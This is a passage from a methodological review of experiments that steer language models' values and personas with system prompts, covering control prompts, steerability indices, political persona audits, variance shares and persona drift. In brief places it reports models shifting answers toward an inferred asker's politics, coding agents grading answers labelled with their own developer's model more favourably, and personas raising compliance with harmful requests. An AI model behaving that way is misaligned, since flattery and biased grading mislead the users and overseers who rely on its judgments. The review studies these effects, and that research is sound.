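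The method does detect effects that are there. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with the gender as written or swapped, and asked for each person's profession. To find the direction of any bias, they used a regression:

change in score = β × d + error

The score is the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse", and d is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male. For the larger model, β was −0.49. In an undecided model, a shift of that size would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. The models usually favored one answer strongly, so gender swaps flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrases did. The regression shows a consistent bias against women being professors, which looks negligible when measured by the flip rate.

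### What a paraphrase cannot settle

Direction matters even more in a steering experiment, where the aim is to move a value one way. Suppose a prompt raises warmth by one point on each of 100 messages, while paraphrases raise it by one point on 50 messages and lower it by one point on the other 50. A test that compares only the sizes of the changes will find no difference, even though only the prompt makes the model warmer on average.

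Yang and colleagues re-examined DiscrimEval, a test in which models make 70 yes-or-no decisions about people. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, yet none of the 14 demographic comparisons showed an effect significantly different from that of paraphrasing. The significance tests did not account for the direction of the changes, so they could have missed a consistent shift toward "yes" or "no".

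A paraphrase is also only one possible baseline, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They tried another on MedPerturb, adding a sentence about a family member who had come to the appointment. Expressive language flipped 10 percentage points more of the larger Llama's answers about managing at home than this added sentence did, but only 2 points more than matched paraphrases did. The added sentence was a much smaller edit than the expressive language, which probably explains much of the gap.

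The right baseline for the bakery prompt is hard to determine because the added sentence contains as many words as the original prompt, so a paraphrase of equal size would have to replace everything. Yang and colleagues' matching reached 153 of 157 targets for edits of up to 5% of tokens, but only 43 of 196 targets above 20%. Large rewordings are also more likely to change the meaning. If they do, the baseline will be too high, and a real effect may not exceed it.

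System prompts pose a further problem because the same wording is used in every conversation. Yang and colleagues reword each medical case separately, so the quirks of wording vary from case to case. But if "counsel" in a system prompt happens to draw warmer replies than "advise", it may do so on every message, and an experimenter who tests only one paraphrase will mistake this quirk for the general effect of rewording.

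When a prompt clearly beats the baseline, this shows only that it has a larger effect than a rewording of similar size. The effect could come from the value, the command or the adjectives in the prompt. Yang and colleagues say their tests measure the average effect of particular texts, not the effect of the attribute itself.

### Hidden attributes

Political scientists had already faced this problem with human readers. A researcher may want to know how military service affects voters' opinion of a candidate, but can only give them biographies to read. In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) treat military service as a hidden attribute of the text, and call the rule for deciding which texts have it a codebook function. Two biographies can both count as showing military service under that rule and still affect voters differently, for instance if only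 one adds that the candidate was dishonourably discharged.

Fong and Grimmer's *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* shows that randomly assigning the texts doesn't solve this. Randomization makes the readers of two texts comparable, but the texts can still differ in attributes other than the one being studied. A simple comparison recovers the studied attribute's effect if the other attributes are unrelated to it or don't affect the outcome.

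Fong and Grimmer illustrate this with invented figures for campaign adverts. Negative adverts lower turnout by 8 percentage points on average, while adverts about policy raise it. Because only a quarter of the negative adverts are about policy, compared with two thirds of the others, the researcher will find a gap in turnout of 10.7 points instead of 8, however many voters take part. In a prompt experiment, user messages take the place of voters, so using more of them won't correct the error either.

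Fong and Grimmer recommend using many texts per condition, but 97% of the 29 survey experiments they reviewed used only one. Many texts allow the researcher to measure other attributes and adjust for them, though the researcher should not adjust for attributes that are part of the treatment. A negative advert usually has a negative tone because it is negative, so adjusting for tone would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. In the bakery prompt, a friendly tone is arguably part of the request for warmth, but length is not. The experimenter should decide which attributes to adjust for before seeing the results. Egami and colleagues suggest developing the codebook on one part of the data and estimating the effect on another, so that nobody can keep revising the definition until an effect appears.

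Language models can write the texts cheaply, but a model asked to change one attribute may change others too. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, point out that models learn which concepts tend to go together, so changing one can affect the others. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, change features inside the model while it writes, but say this is rarely "surgical" either.

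Both teams adjust for the leftover differences by turning each text into a list of numbers. A list that is too crude misses differences that affect the outcome, while a very detailed one identifies exactly which texts have the attribute, leaving no comparable texts without it. Feldman and colleagues therefore remove the information about the attribute from the list before they adjust. Such methods need many texts (Imai and Nakamura's simulations use 4,000 biographies). An experimenter with a few dozen prompts would do better to balance the prompts' other features while writing them.

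### What a model reads into a value

A well-balanced set of texts can still mislead, because the model may infer things that none of the texts mention. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to act as a customer and varied the prices of 40 supermarket products from zero to twice the regular price. They also asked what the customer had paid last time or what a competing product cost, and the answers rose with the price. The model seemed to infer something about the shop or the market from a high price, although the experimenters had set it. As a result, simulated purchases first rose with the price and then fell, whereas about 1,000 people who answered a similar survey bought less as the price rose.

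A value can suggest a person's background in the same way. Suppose a model prompted with "You value tradition" advises a user to wait until marriage before moving in with a partner. The model may be giving weight to custom, or answering as the kind of person it associates with tradition, perhaps someone older, religious and conservative. In the second case, the prompt might also change its advice about alcohol or taxes. Testing more wordings won't separate the two explanations, because every sentence that asks for tradition can suggest the same person.

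Whether this is an error depends on the claim. Schwartz's definition of tradition includes respect for religious customs, so a more religious reply may be part of the intended effect, but a change in party politics is not. The experimenter can check for such a change by adapting Gui and Toubia's fill-in-the-blank test, asking the model in a fresh conversation for the age, religion and politics of the person it is playing. The answers would show what the model associates with the prompt, but not whether those associations affected its advice.

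Stating the background in the prompt, an obvious remedy, can make the stated details artificially salient. When Gui and Toubia told their simulated customers what a competing product cost, the customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often ignore the other price. In another of their tests, as the number of personal details rose gradually from 14 to 30, the predictions became more accurate at first and then less. Similarly, a persona described as "not religious" might bring up religion without being asked.

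Gui and Toubia recommend describing the experiment instead. In their revised prompt, they told the model that the price was drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer saw only one price. This reduced the error, measured against people's answers, by 1% to over 60% across a series of GPT models. But the revised prompt is itself a compound treatment, because it also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customer behaviour. Some of the improvement may have come from the new role.

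For the tradition prompt, such a statement might read, "This value was chosen at random and implies nothing about age, religion or politics." But it mentions details that should stay in the background, and Lin warns that revealing an experiment can alter the process under study. A developer's real prompt wouldn't include the statement either, though it could still be useful as an extra condition. If adding it undid the change in advice about taxes but not the change in advice about living together, inferred politics would be a likely cause of the change about taxes.

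The experimenter can also randomize the background, making half of the personas young and half old under both the treatment and control prompts. Age would still be salient, but equally so in both groups, and the experimenter could test whether the effect of tradition depends on age.

### Choosing the control prompts

Each control prompt can rule out a different explanation. The bakery adviser's treatment prompt adds "Be warm and encouraging", and each example below replaces that with another four-word sentence.

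| Type of prompt | Example | Explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text of equal length | "Answer in British English." | Any added instruction has this effect | Whether any value would do |
| Unrelated value | "Be curious and original." | Naming any value has this effect | Whether the particular wording matters |
| Opposite value | "Be strict and critical." | The model becomes warmer whichever way the prompt points | How much each prompt contributes |
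| Another wording version | "Be kind and supportive." | One sentence has an unusual effect | Whether all versions suggest the same background |

Suppose 50% of replies are encouraging with no added sentence, 54% with the neutral one, 62% with the unrelated value and 80% with the treatment. The treatment's total effect is 30 percentage points. Of these, 4 also appear with the neutral sentence and another 8 with the unrelated value, which leaves 18 that depend on asking for warmth. This estimate depends on the choice of unrelated value. Asking for curiosity might make replies livelier and so more encouraging, in which case the true figure would be higher than 18. Averaging the results from several unrelated values is safer.

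If the opposite-value prompt lowers the share to 35%, the gap between it and the treatment prompt is 45 points. A gap that large is easier to detect, and the two prompts can be coded in a regression as d = +1 and d = −1. But the experiment still needs a neutral prompt to show how much of the gap each prompt produced.

Using several wordings works best if the experimenter puts every value into the same sentence patterns, such as "Be …", "Founders should find you …" and "A good adviser is …". The pattern is then unrelated to the value, as Fong and Grimmer's condition requires. The experimenter can report the effect of asking for warmth, averaged over a stated mix of patterns, which Egami and colleagues call the average marginal component effect.

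Vocabulary is harder to balance, because words for warmth naturally appear in requests for it. Imai and Nakamura's method assumes that a researcher can change the attribute without changing the text's other relevant features, which is doubtful here. Two more prompts would help. "Start with what the founder has done well" is a request for warmth that doesn't use a word for it, and "Don't be warm or encouraging" uses such words to request the opposite. If the first prompt makes the replies more encouraging and the second makes them less so, the model isn't just repeating words from its prompt.

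## Measures of how far and how evenly a prompt steers

Good control prompts can show that asking for warmth makes the bakery adviser warmer, but not whether asking for strictness would change it as much, or how it compares with a model that was warmer to begin with. Both comparisons need a common scale, and the results can depend on which scale is used.

### An index that starts from the baseline

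Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, describe a model's behaviour as a profile, the distribution of its scores on a set of test prompts. Steerability is how far a prompt can shift this profile from its unsteered baseline. They steered models with system prompts that included the words "You abide by the following principles" and listed one or more statements, such as that it is important to do a thorough job. They then asked the model, yes or no, whether it would make other statements. Some of these expressed the same trait as the listed principles and some expressed its opposite, so that a habit of answering yes would not be mistaken for the trait.

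The index for steering towards a trait is:

γ⁺ = [W(p, p⁺) − W(q, p⁺)] / W(p⁺, p⁻)

Here p is the baseline profile and q is the profile under the prompt. p⁺ and p⁻ are the profiles of models whose every answer favours or opposes the trait, respectively. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. An index of 0 means the prompt had no effect, and a negative index means it steered the model in the opposite direction from the one intended.

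Suppose each profile is narrow enough to treat as a single number between 0 and 1, so that W is just the difference between two numbers. A model starts at 0.7 for warmth. A warm prompt raises it to 0.9 and a strict prompt lowers it to 0.3:

towards warmth: (0.3 − 0.1) / 1 = 0.2

towards strictness: (0.7 − 0.3) / 1 = 0.4

The warm prompt covered 67% of the 0.3 available above the baseline, while the strict prompt covered 57% of the 0.7 below it. The strict prompt looks twice as effective because the index divides both shifts by the whole range. For the same reason, no prompt could have scored above 0.3 for warmth with this model.

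The baseline affects how to interpret the published results, which come from six small models and are now mainly of historical interest. With one principle in the prompt, Llama 3 8B moved an average of 0.22 towards a trait and 0.56 away from it. Miehling and colleagues conclude that models tend to be easier to steer in the negative direction. But a model can only move down by 0.56 if it starts at 0.56 or higher, which leaves at most 0.44 for moving up. If the average baseline was about 0.72, the prompts covered about 78% of the available distance in both directions. The baseline and the share of the available distance covered are therefore worth reporting along with the index.

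### Seven models and twelve political personas

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) applied similar ideas to newer commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. They gave seven models a 70-item political questionnaire scored from 0 to 100 on four axes. A score of 100 is furthest left on the economic axis, most libertarian on the government axis and most progressive on the society axis. Scores on the fourth axis, which contrasts national with international loyalties, moved much less than those on the other three.

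The researchers wrote 12 personas of 70 to 250 words each and put one at a time in the system prompt. The personas were economically left-wing, economically right-wing, libertarian or authoritarian, each at three strengths. A thirteenth condition, the baseline, had no persona. Each of the 7 models answered all 70 items ten times in each condition, for a total of 63,700 responses.

The main measure is displacement, the distance between a model's average position with a persona and its average position without one. Bućan and colleagues calculate it from the changes on the economic axis (Δe) and the society axis (Δs):

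d = √(Δe² + Δs²)

Average displacement across the 12 personas ranged from 24.0 points for DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 to 33.3 for Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. The models' confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so their exact order is uncertain.

The models also tended to change their answers to the same questions. With the strongest authoritarian persona, the rank correlation between two models' changes across the 70 items averaged 0.79. The researchers saw only the outputs, so they can't say why. A simple possibility is that the personas and the questions both state political views openly, so any model that understands them will change the same answers.

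Displacement measures how far a model moved, and proximity measures how close it ended up to the extreme that the persona represents. The two measures can rank personas differently. Suppose a model starts at 70 on an economic axis that runs from 0 (right) to 100 (left). A left-wing persona that moves it to 95 shifts it by 25 points and leaves it 5 points from the left extreme. A right-wing persona that moves it to 15 shifts it further, by 55 points, but leaves it 15 points from the right extreme.

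The audit found this pattern on the economic axis. These are the averages for the strongest version of each persona:

| Persona | Displacement | Distance left to the extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| Libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |
| Authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |

All seven models started on the progressive side of the social axis, and all but Grok 4.3 started on the left of the economic axis, so right-wing personas had further to move them. Bućan and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to these starting positions rather than to models complying more readily with right-wing or authoritarian prompts.

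That explanation fits the economic results better than the authoritarian ones. In the last two rows of the table, the authoritarian persona moved the models further than the libertarian one and got them closer to the extreme. These two personas were mainly about authority and liberty, so the government axis is a fairer test. The average baseline on that axis was about 56, close to the centre. The authoritarian persona lowered the score by 49.9 points, or 89% of the available distance, while the libertarian persona raised it by 29.3 points, or 67%. An off-centre baseline can't explain this gap. The models may be easier to steer towards authority, or the authoritarian persona may be more forcefully written. Each persona had only one wording, so the audit can't separate these two explanations.

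The baseline also depends on the prompt. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) describes an experiment that kept political questions and answer options fixed and changed only the asker's stated identity. Six frontier models leaned left with the usual test prompt, but telling them that the asker was a conservative Republican shifted their answers considerably. If a model guesses who is asking when the prompt doesn't say, that guess affects its "no persona" answers, and the distance measured from them partly reflects it.

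Neutral answers also complicate the baseline. Without a persona, Qwen3.6 Max Preview chose "neutral" 81.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 6.4%. A model that mostly answers "neutral" scores near 50 on every axis, whatever it might say if pressed. Some of Qwen's large displacement may therefore reflect a shift from neutrality to taking sides rather than a change of sides.

### Extreme prompts and forced answers

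A stronger persona did not always have a stronger effect. Five of the seven models scored less left-wing on economics with the strongest left-wing persona than with the middle one. Three of them also had a smaller overall displacement. Bućan and colleagues call this saturation and treat it as evidence against pure sycophancy, since a model that merely agrees with its prompt should give more extreme answers when the prompt is more extreme.

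The evidence for this is weak, and the researchers treat the counts as descriptive. With the strongest persona, the models were on average within 8 points of the end of the scale, leaving little room for a further increase. If the two versions were equally effective and each model was as likely to go up as down, five or more of the seven would go down 23% of the time. The content of the personas may also matter. The strongest one is a revolutionary who regards all wealth as theft and could disagree with a proposal to regulate companies because it leaves them in private hands. That answer would register as a move to the right on the questionnaire.

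The stronger personas were slightly longer, so prompt length could explain some of their effect. To test this, the researchers wrote a neutral persona of 228 words, the "Reflective Inquirer", and ran it on DeepSeek-Chat v3.1. It moved the model 3.9 points from the baseline, versus an average of 37.8 for the four strongest political personas. Length therefore explains little of the effect on this model, and the other six models probably wouldn't differ enough to change the conclusion.

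The answer format is a more serious limitation. The models had to choose one of five labels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", without explanation. A model that would otherwise write a balanced answer about a tax has to pick a single label, and a persona may be enough to change which one it picks. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that this can exaggerate steerability. They also let DeepSeek refuse questions under three of the strongest personas, and it refused only 5 out of 420. This suggests that DeepSeek would rarely have refused if the original format had allowed it, but it doesn't show that the personas would have shifted its essays as much as its labels.

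Persona and questionnaire also overlap heavily here, as they did in the experiments that named a value. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* reports that persona prompts made models' self-descriptions more consistent between conversations but didn't make their behaviour match those descriptions. The audit is good evidence that a system prompt can greatly change a model's political answers. It included no users who argued back, so it didn't test how well a persona holds up when they do.

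### What a share of variance depends on

The audit's most quotable result is that the prompt mattered far more than the model. It comes from a calculation that divides the variation in scores among its sources. For each factor:

η² = sum of squares for the factor / total sum of squares

The sum of squares for the prompt adds up the squared distances between each prompt's average score and the overall average. Prompts accounted for 88% of the variance on the economic axis and 93% on the society axis. Differences between the models' averages accounted for 2.5% and 0.7%.

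Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found almost the reverse. They gave seven models three political questionnaires. Differences between models accounted for 90% to 98% of the variance on the five axes they report, and differences between prompts accounted for less than 2%. But their prompts differed only in a short phrase before each question, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" or "State your opinion on the following proposition", and none assigned a persona.

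A small example shows how both results can be right. Two models differ slightly, so that one scores 5 points above the average and the other 5 below. Each answers under two opposite personas, which add or subtract 40 points. The four scores are 95, 85, 15 and 5:

personas: 4 × 40² = 6,400

models: 4 × 5² = 100

share due to personas: 6,400 / 6,500 = 98%

If the personas add or subtract only 4 points, their sum of squares is 4 × 4² = 64 and their share is 64/164 = 39%. The models' share rises from 2% to 61%, although the differences between the models haven't changed. A share of variance therefore depends on the conditions the researchers chose as well as on the models. An experimenter can make prompts look powerful by including extreme personas, such as a revolutionary and a reactionary, or make models look stable by changing only a few words of the instructions.

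Bućan and colleagues accept that their wide range of personas partly guarantees the high share for prompts. They argue that the low share for models was not guaranteed, because it would have been higher if the models had not moved in response to the prompts. They are right that the low share shows the models moved, but it doesn't show that the models were similar. In the example, a 10-point difference between models gives them a share of 2% or 61%, depending on the personas.

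The share of variance due to models is also a poor measure of which model is easier to steer. Suppose one model scores 90 and 10 under two opposite personas, while another scores 60 and 40. Both average 50, so the models' share is zero, even though the first model moves four times as far. The difference appears in the interaction, the variance that arises because models respond differently to the same prompt. Here the interaction accounts for 26% of the variance and the personas for the other 74%. In the audit, the interaction accounted for 8.4% on the economic axis and 5.1% on the society axis, several times the models' share.

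Wording may still affect results despite Sakhawat and colleagues' low figure for prompts, because ten near-identical phrases cover only a small part of what an experimenter might change without intending to change the values expressed. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that language, instruction phrasing and answer format each added significant variance to most models' political scores.

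The choice of outcome to measure matters as much as the range of conditions. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) built small social networks in which every user was a language model. Each persona came from a real account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and consisted of a name, a short biography and some earlier posts. They rotated the personas among the models so that a popular persona would not give one model a lasting advantage, and counted how many comments each agent received per post.

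The model explained more of this outcome than the persona did. The shares were 10.2% and 8.6% with two models in the network, 15.6% and 7.0% with three, and 31.7% and 5.6% with four. Most of the model effect in the largest networks came from one model, gpt-oss-20b, whose posts attracted far more comments than the others'.

| Study | Conditions besides the model | Outcome | Share due to prompt or persona | Share due to model |
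|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bućan and colleagues | 12 political personas and a baseline | Economic and society scores | 88% and 93% | 2.5% and 0.7% |
| Sakhawat and colleagues | Ten phrasings of an instruction | Scores on five political axes | 0.4% to 1.7% | 90% to 98% |
| Roytburg and Ippolito | Personas from Moltbook accounts | Comments per post, four models | 5.6% | 31.7% |

This is consistent with the audit, because comments per post measure how appealing other models found the writing, and nobody chose the personas to be opposites in that respect. The agents did express their personas. A simple classifier correctly identified which of 43 personas had written a text in 33% of cases, compared with 2.3% by chance. So a persona can be recognizable in a model's writing and still have little effect on a particular outcome.

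The simulation also illustrates a problem with these shares. A factor with 43 categories will seem to explain some variance by chance, because each category's average fits the noise in its own data. Roytburg and Ippolito checked for this by testing predictions on held-out data. In the four-model networks, the model still explained 32% of the variance, but the persona's share fell to −7%, which means that predictions based on persona were worse than using the overall average. An experiment with dozens of prompts and few conversations for each needs the same check.

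For the bakery adviser, it would be more useful to report that a prompt raised encouragement by 30 percentage points for one model and 12 for another. Those figures don't change if someone adds a more extreme prompt to the study.

### Side effects

A prompt can change the intended trait as planned and also cause unwanted changes in other traits. Miehling and colleagues could not detect this, because they tested each model only on the trait they were steering. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) tested for it in a simpler task than value steering. They asked models to rewrite texts and measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They calculated the scores with fixed formulas, so no labelling model could introduce errors.

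Each text is then a point in a space with four dimensions, and a request defines a second point where the rewritten text should be. The steering error is the distance between that goal and the actual result. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts:

miscalibration = error along the requested direction / requested movement

orthogonality = error at right angles to that direction / actual movement

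To apply this to values, suppose a developer wants to raise warmth by 0.3 and leave accuracy unchanged, but the prompt raises warmth by 0.2 and lowers accuracy by 0.2. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.3 = 0.33, so someone measuring only warmth would see two thirds of the intended increase. Orthogonality is 0.2/√(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.71, because accuracy changed as much as warmth did.

Sideways movement of this size was normal in the rewriting task. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median orthogonality of 0.718. Larger and newer models were better at changing a text by the right amount, but hardly better at avoiding sideways movement. The 0.718 figure somewhat overstates side effects in the usual sense of unrequested changes, because each request named three of the four attributes, and a model that changed all three in the wrong proportions also scored badly.

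When asked to make texts harder to read, with no request to change their formality, Llama 3.3 70B also made them more formal. Its steering error was higher when difficulty and formality had to change in opposite directions (0.535) than when they had to change in the same direction (0.404).

More detailed instructions, without the usual warning to change nothing else, cut the median miscalibration of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.667 to 0.444, but orthogonality stayed high with every prompt tested. Choosing the best of several replies reduced orthogonality, so the model could produce rewrites with lower orthogonality but rarely did. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

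A low rate of side effects is not enough either, because a model that returns a text unchanged causes no side effects but hasn't done what the user asked. In a smaller test, Llama 3.1 8B returned 13.2% of the texts unchanged.

In a follow-up to the political audit, Bućan and colleagues found that personas also shifted values they didn't mention. They wrote four personas that stated a position on economics and on government but never mentioned the society axis. The models' society scores still varied by 32 to 62 points between these personas, compared with 50 to 83 points on the economic axis. The right-wing authoritarian persona made all seven models socially traditional, while the other three left them all progressive.

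In another follow-up, the personas specified combinations of economic and social views. All seven models came 6 to 13 points closer to the familiar combinations (left-wing and progressive, or right-wing and traditional) than to the unusual ones. This resembles the trouble with hard but informal texts. But some of the questionnaire's items count towards more than one axis, so answering them can move a second score even if the model changes only the view the persona specified. Separating the models' behaviour from this scoring effect would require a different questionnaire.

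The same problem could arise with warmth and rigour. Suppose one prompt raises the share of encouraging replies to bakery plans from 50% to 80% and leaves the share that mention the rent at 90%. A second prompt has the same effect on encouragement but reduces mentions of the rent to 45%, so half the founders who would otherwise have heard about the rent would not. The experimenter can directly request the unusual combination of warmth and rigour, with a prompt such as "Be warm, and name every serious risk", and check whether both rates stay high.

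## Whether prompted values reach behaviour and last

Suppose the prompt "Be warm, and name every serious risk" makes the adviser more encouraging, and it still mentions the rent. That result comes only from first replies to business plans. To support the claim about character, the warmth must also carry over to other tasks, last through a long conversation and persist when a founder objects to it.

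### From stated values to advice and tasks

The values a model states may not affect what it does, even when no prompt has steered them. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. They asked five frontier models to choose between every pair of 72 potential donation recipients, and ranked the recipients by the results. When the models ranked 36 of them directly, the order was almost the same. In separate conversations, the models then advised a user on donating, answered reading questions and carried out agentic tasks, which take several steps and involve tools such as web search. For the questions and tasks, the researchers told the models in the prompt that success would earn one of the recipients a donation.

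| What the model did | Relation to its preferences |
|---|---|
| Recommended one of two recipients | Rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Divided $100,000 among 36 recipients | Rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refused to recommend either recipient | More refusals for less-preferred recipients, 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answered reading questions correctly | Rank correlation of −0.24 to 0.64 |
| Completed agentic tasks | No significant difference for any model |

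The strong result for advice is not very surprising, since asking which recipient a model prefers is close to asking which one deserves a donation. The effect on reading was tiny even in the model where it was clearest, whose accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred recipients to 89.5% for its favourites.

The agentic tasks could not have revealed an effect that small. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, each model made 400 attempts for its five favourite recipients and 400 for its five least favourite. If the attempts are independent and about 70% succeed, the margin of error on the difference in success rates is about 6 percentage points.

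In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) did find effects on agentic work. They asked coding agents to grade a file of answers that one model had written but that were labelled as coming from several. Claude Code gave higher grades to answers labelled Claude 3 Opus than to those labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. An instruction to grade fairly removed Claude Code's bias but not Codex's. In an exploratory test, models also put more effort into a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Grading leaves more room for preferences than a hacking challenge with one right answer, which may explain part of the disagreement with Slama and colleagues.

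Both studies concern preferences that the models already had, so neither measures how far a prompt can instil one. They do show that a preference can be stable and shape advice without detectably affecting other work. So a developer whose prompt makes the adviser's advice warmer can't assume that it also changes the adviser's spreadsheets. A prompt could also affect work that an existing preference doesn't, because it can name the task. In Anthropic's trial with Claude Code, the prompt told the agent which analytical options to favour, and most participants chose them. But the agent didn't have to infer those options from a general value.

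Prompts that name only a trait seem to transfer less well to behaviour. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models an agreeable persona and checked how often they changed their answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. They also gave the models a self-controlled persona and measured their risk-taking in a card game. They then used regression to estimate how well self-reports and behaviour each predicted whether the prompt contained the persona. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds of an agreeable persona by about 52 (e^3.95). The same rise in changing answers after disagreement multiplied them by 1.03 (e^0.03). Results varied a little across three wordings of the persona, but risk-taking did not predict the self-controlled persona with any of them.

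The choice of behaviour may account for some of this gap. Han and colleagues expected agreeable models to give way because agreeable people tend to, but a model can be kind to a user without abandoning its view of a dilemma. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a later study by much the same group, asked about intentions for the specific task, such as flipping cards carefully. On three tasks, these intentions predicted behaviour about as well as people's intentions do (a correlation of 0.40) when the questions and the task shared a conversation. In separate conversations, the correlation for giving way to users fell sharply, and persona prompts did not restore it. When the conversation is shared, the model's stated intention is still in its context as it acts. Anyone who asks the adviser how warm it intends to be should therefore test its advice in a fresh conversation.

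A prompt may fail even when it tells a model to follow its own stated values. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models, once from abstract comparisons and once from the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. They then put each model's stated ranking in its system prompt and repeated the dilemmas. A few small models' choices moved closer to the ranking, but many models' choices moved further from it, including those of the Claude models, which did so consistently.

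A ranked list of 16 values is hard to apply to a choice between two actions, so a shorter prompt might do better. Mahajan and colleagues cite an experiment in which system prompts improved agreement by about 23% with three values and 4% with six. The size of the gap also depends on which answers researchers allow. When Llama 3.1 405B could answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the abstract comparisons, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to 0.7.

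The same kind of gap appears in written advice. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, collected 4,941 everyday dilemmas. For each dilemma, a model stated which of Schwartz's ten values good advice should encourage or discourage, then wrote the advice. A labelling model scored the advice for the same values. The agreement between GPT-4o's stated values and its advice was 0.45, where 1 is perfect and random labels score about 0.30. Reasoning step by step before writing lowered GPT-4o's score to 0.42. Two small open models also became less consistent when they reasoned first, while Gemini 3 Flash became slightly more consistent.

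These scores probably exaggerate the inconsistency. They count a value as neutral if the advice doesn't mention it, so a model that endorses six values and writes about three of them gets a lower score for being brief. Labelling errors lower the scores further.

### How long the effect lasts

Much of the best evidence on stability comes from personas with ADHD symptoms rather than personas with particular values. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models personas with low, moderate or high levels of symptoms, or no persona. Each model described a working day and rated itself on a clinical questionnaire. Three of the models then rated the descriptions without seeing the persona. Across 3,473 separate conversations, the persona explained 92% of the variance in self-ratings and 90% in the ratings of the descriptions. As with the political personas,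 these shares are high partly because the researchers chose personas that differed widely.

The moderate persona's score varied with the prompt's wording, even though the three versions of the prompt explained less than 1% of the variance. The persona rated itself 21.1 out of 36 when the prompt described its symptoms in words and 15.1 when the prompt gave them as numbers. For the high persona, the numerical version produced a slightly higher score, so the differences partly cancelled out.

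In a second experiment, the models talked with a neutral partner for 18 turns. Self-ratings barely changed between turns 6 and 18, but outside ratings fell by 3.5 points for the high persona and 2.4 for the moderate one. A developer who checked the persona only by asking the model to rate itself would have missed the decline.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) assigned seven models the roles of fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds, and used the same models without a persona as controls. Over time, the models became less like their characters and more like the controls. Their resemblance to the characters declined more when users asked for things like recipes and travel plans than when they interviewed the character. The personas initially made the models more likely to follow harmful requests, but this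 effect also faded. All the dialogues fitted within the models' context windows (the amount of text they can take in at once), so the instructions were still available to them.

Kim and colleagues found a similar decline for values. They put a value instruction in the first turn of a 100-turn conversation, and its effect on benevolence drifted towards neutral, slightly faster when the instruction was to reject the value.

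An average over the whole conversation can hide a decline in the steering effect. In one condition of *Model vs. User* (2026), which sets steered models against users with their own values, all four steering methods moved replies towards power for three or four turns. With one method, replies moved back and favoured universalism by turn 7, while with another they stayed on the side of power throughout. For two of the three models, a positive average effect in this condition came from a strong start that faded well before the end.

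*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports much more stability. In its simulated societies, no more than 6.4% of any model's personas drifted from their early value positions, even under the strict definition. This measure may understate change because it compares a persona's first two conversations with its full history, including those two. It also doesn't capture a larger problem, which is that a stable persona may not match its description. Many personas began with traditional values and a balance between survival values, which put economic and physical security first, and self-expression values. They stayed traditional but ended up on the survival side.

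Repeating the prompt helps reduce persona drift. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns with four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Reinserting the full persona mid-conversation reduced the rate of drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. Custom instructions from a monitoring model reduced it by 87%. However, the monitor saw the persona's scores on the same questionnaire items the researchers used to measure drift, so it could correct those items directly, and the improvement might be smaller on other measures.

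A model's default manner can drift as well. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) questioned 23 models after the transcript of a long coding session and after meaningless filler of the same length. A model that claims no favourite programming language in a fresh chat might choose Python after the session. On a scale from 0 to 3, seventeen models were at least 0.3 points further from their usual assistant manner after the session than after the filler. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models without a system prompt drifted most in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and only slightly while coding.

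A test of the bakery prompt therefore has to follow the control prompt through the conversation too:

effect at turn t = mean under treatment at turn t − mean under control at turn t

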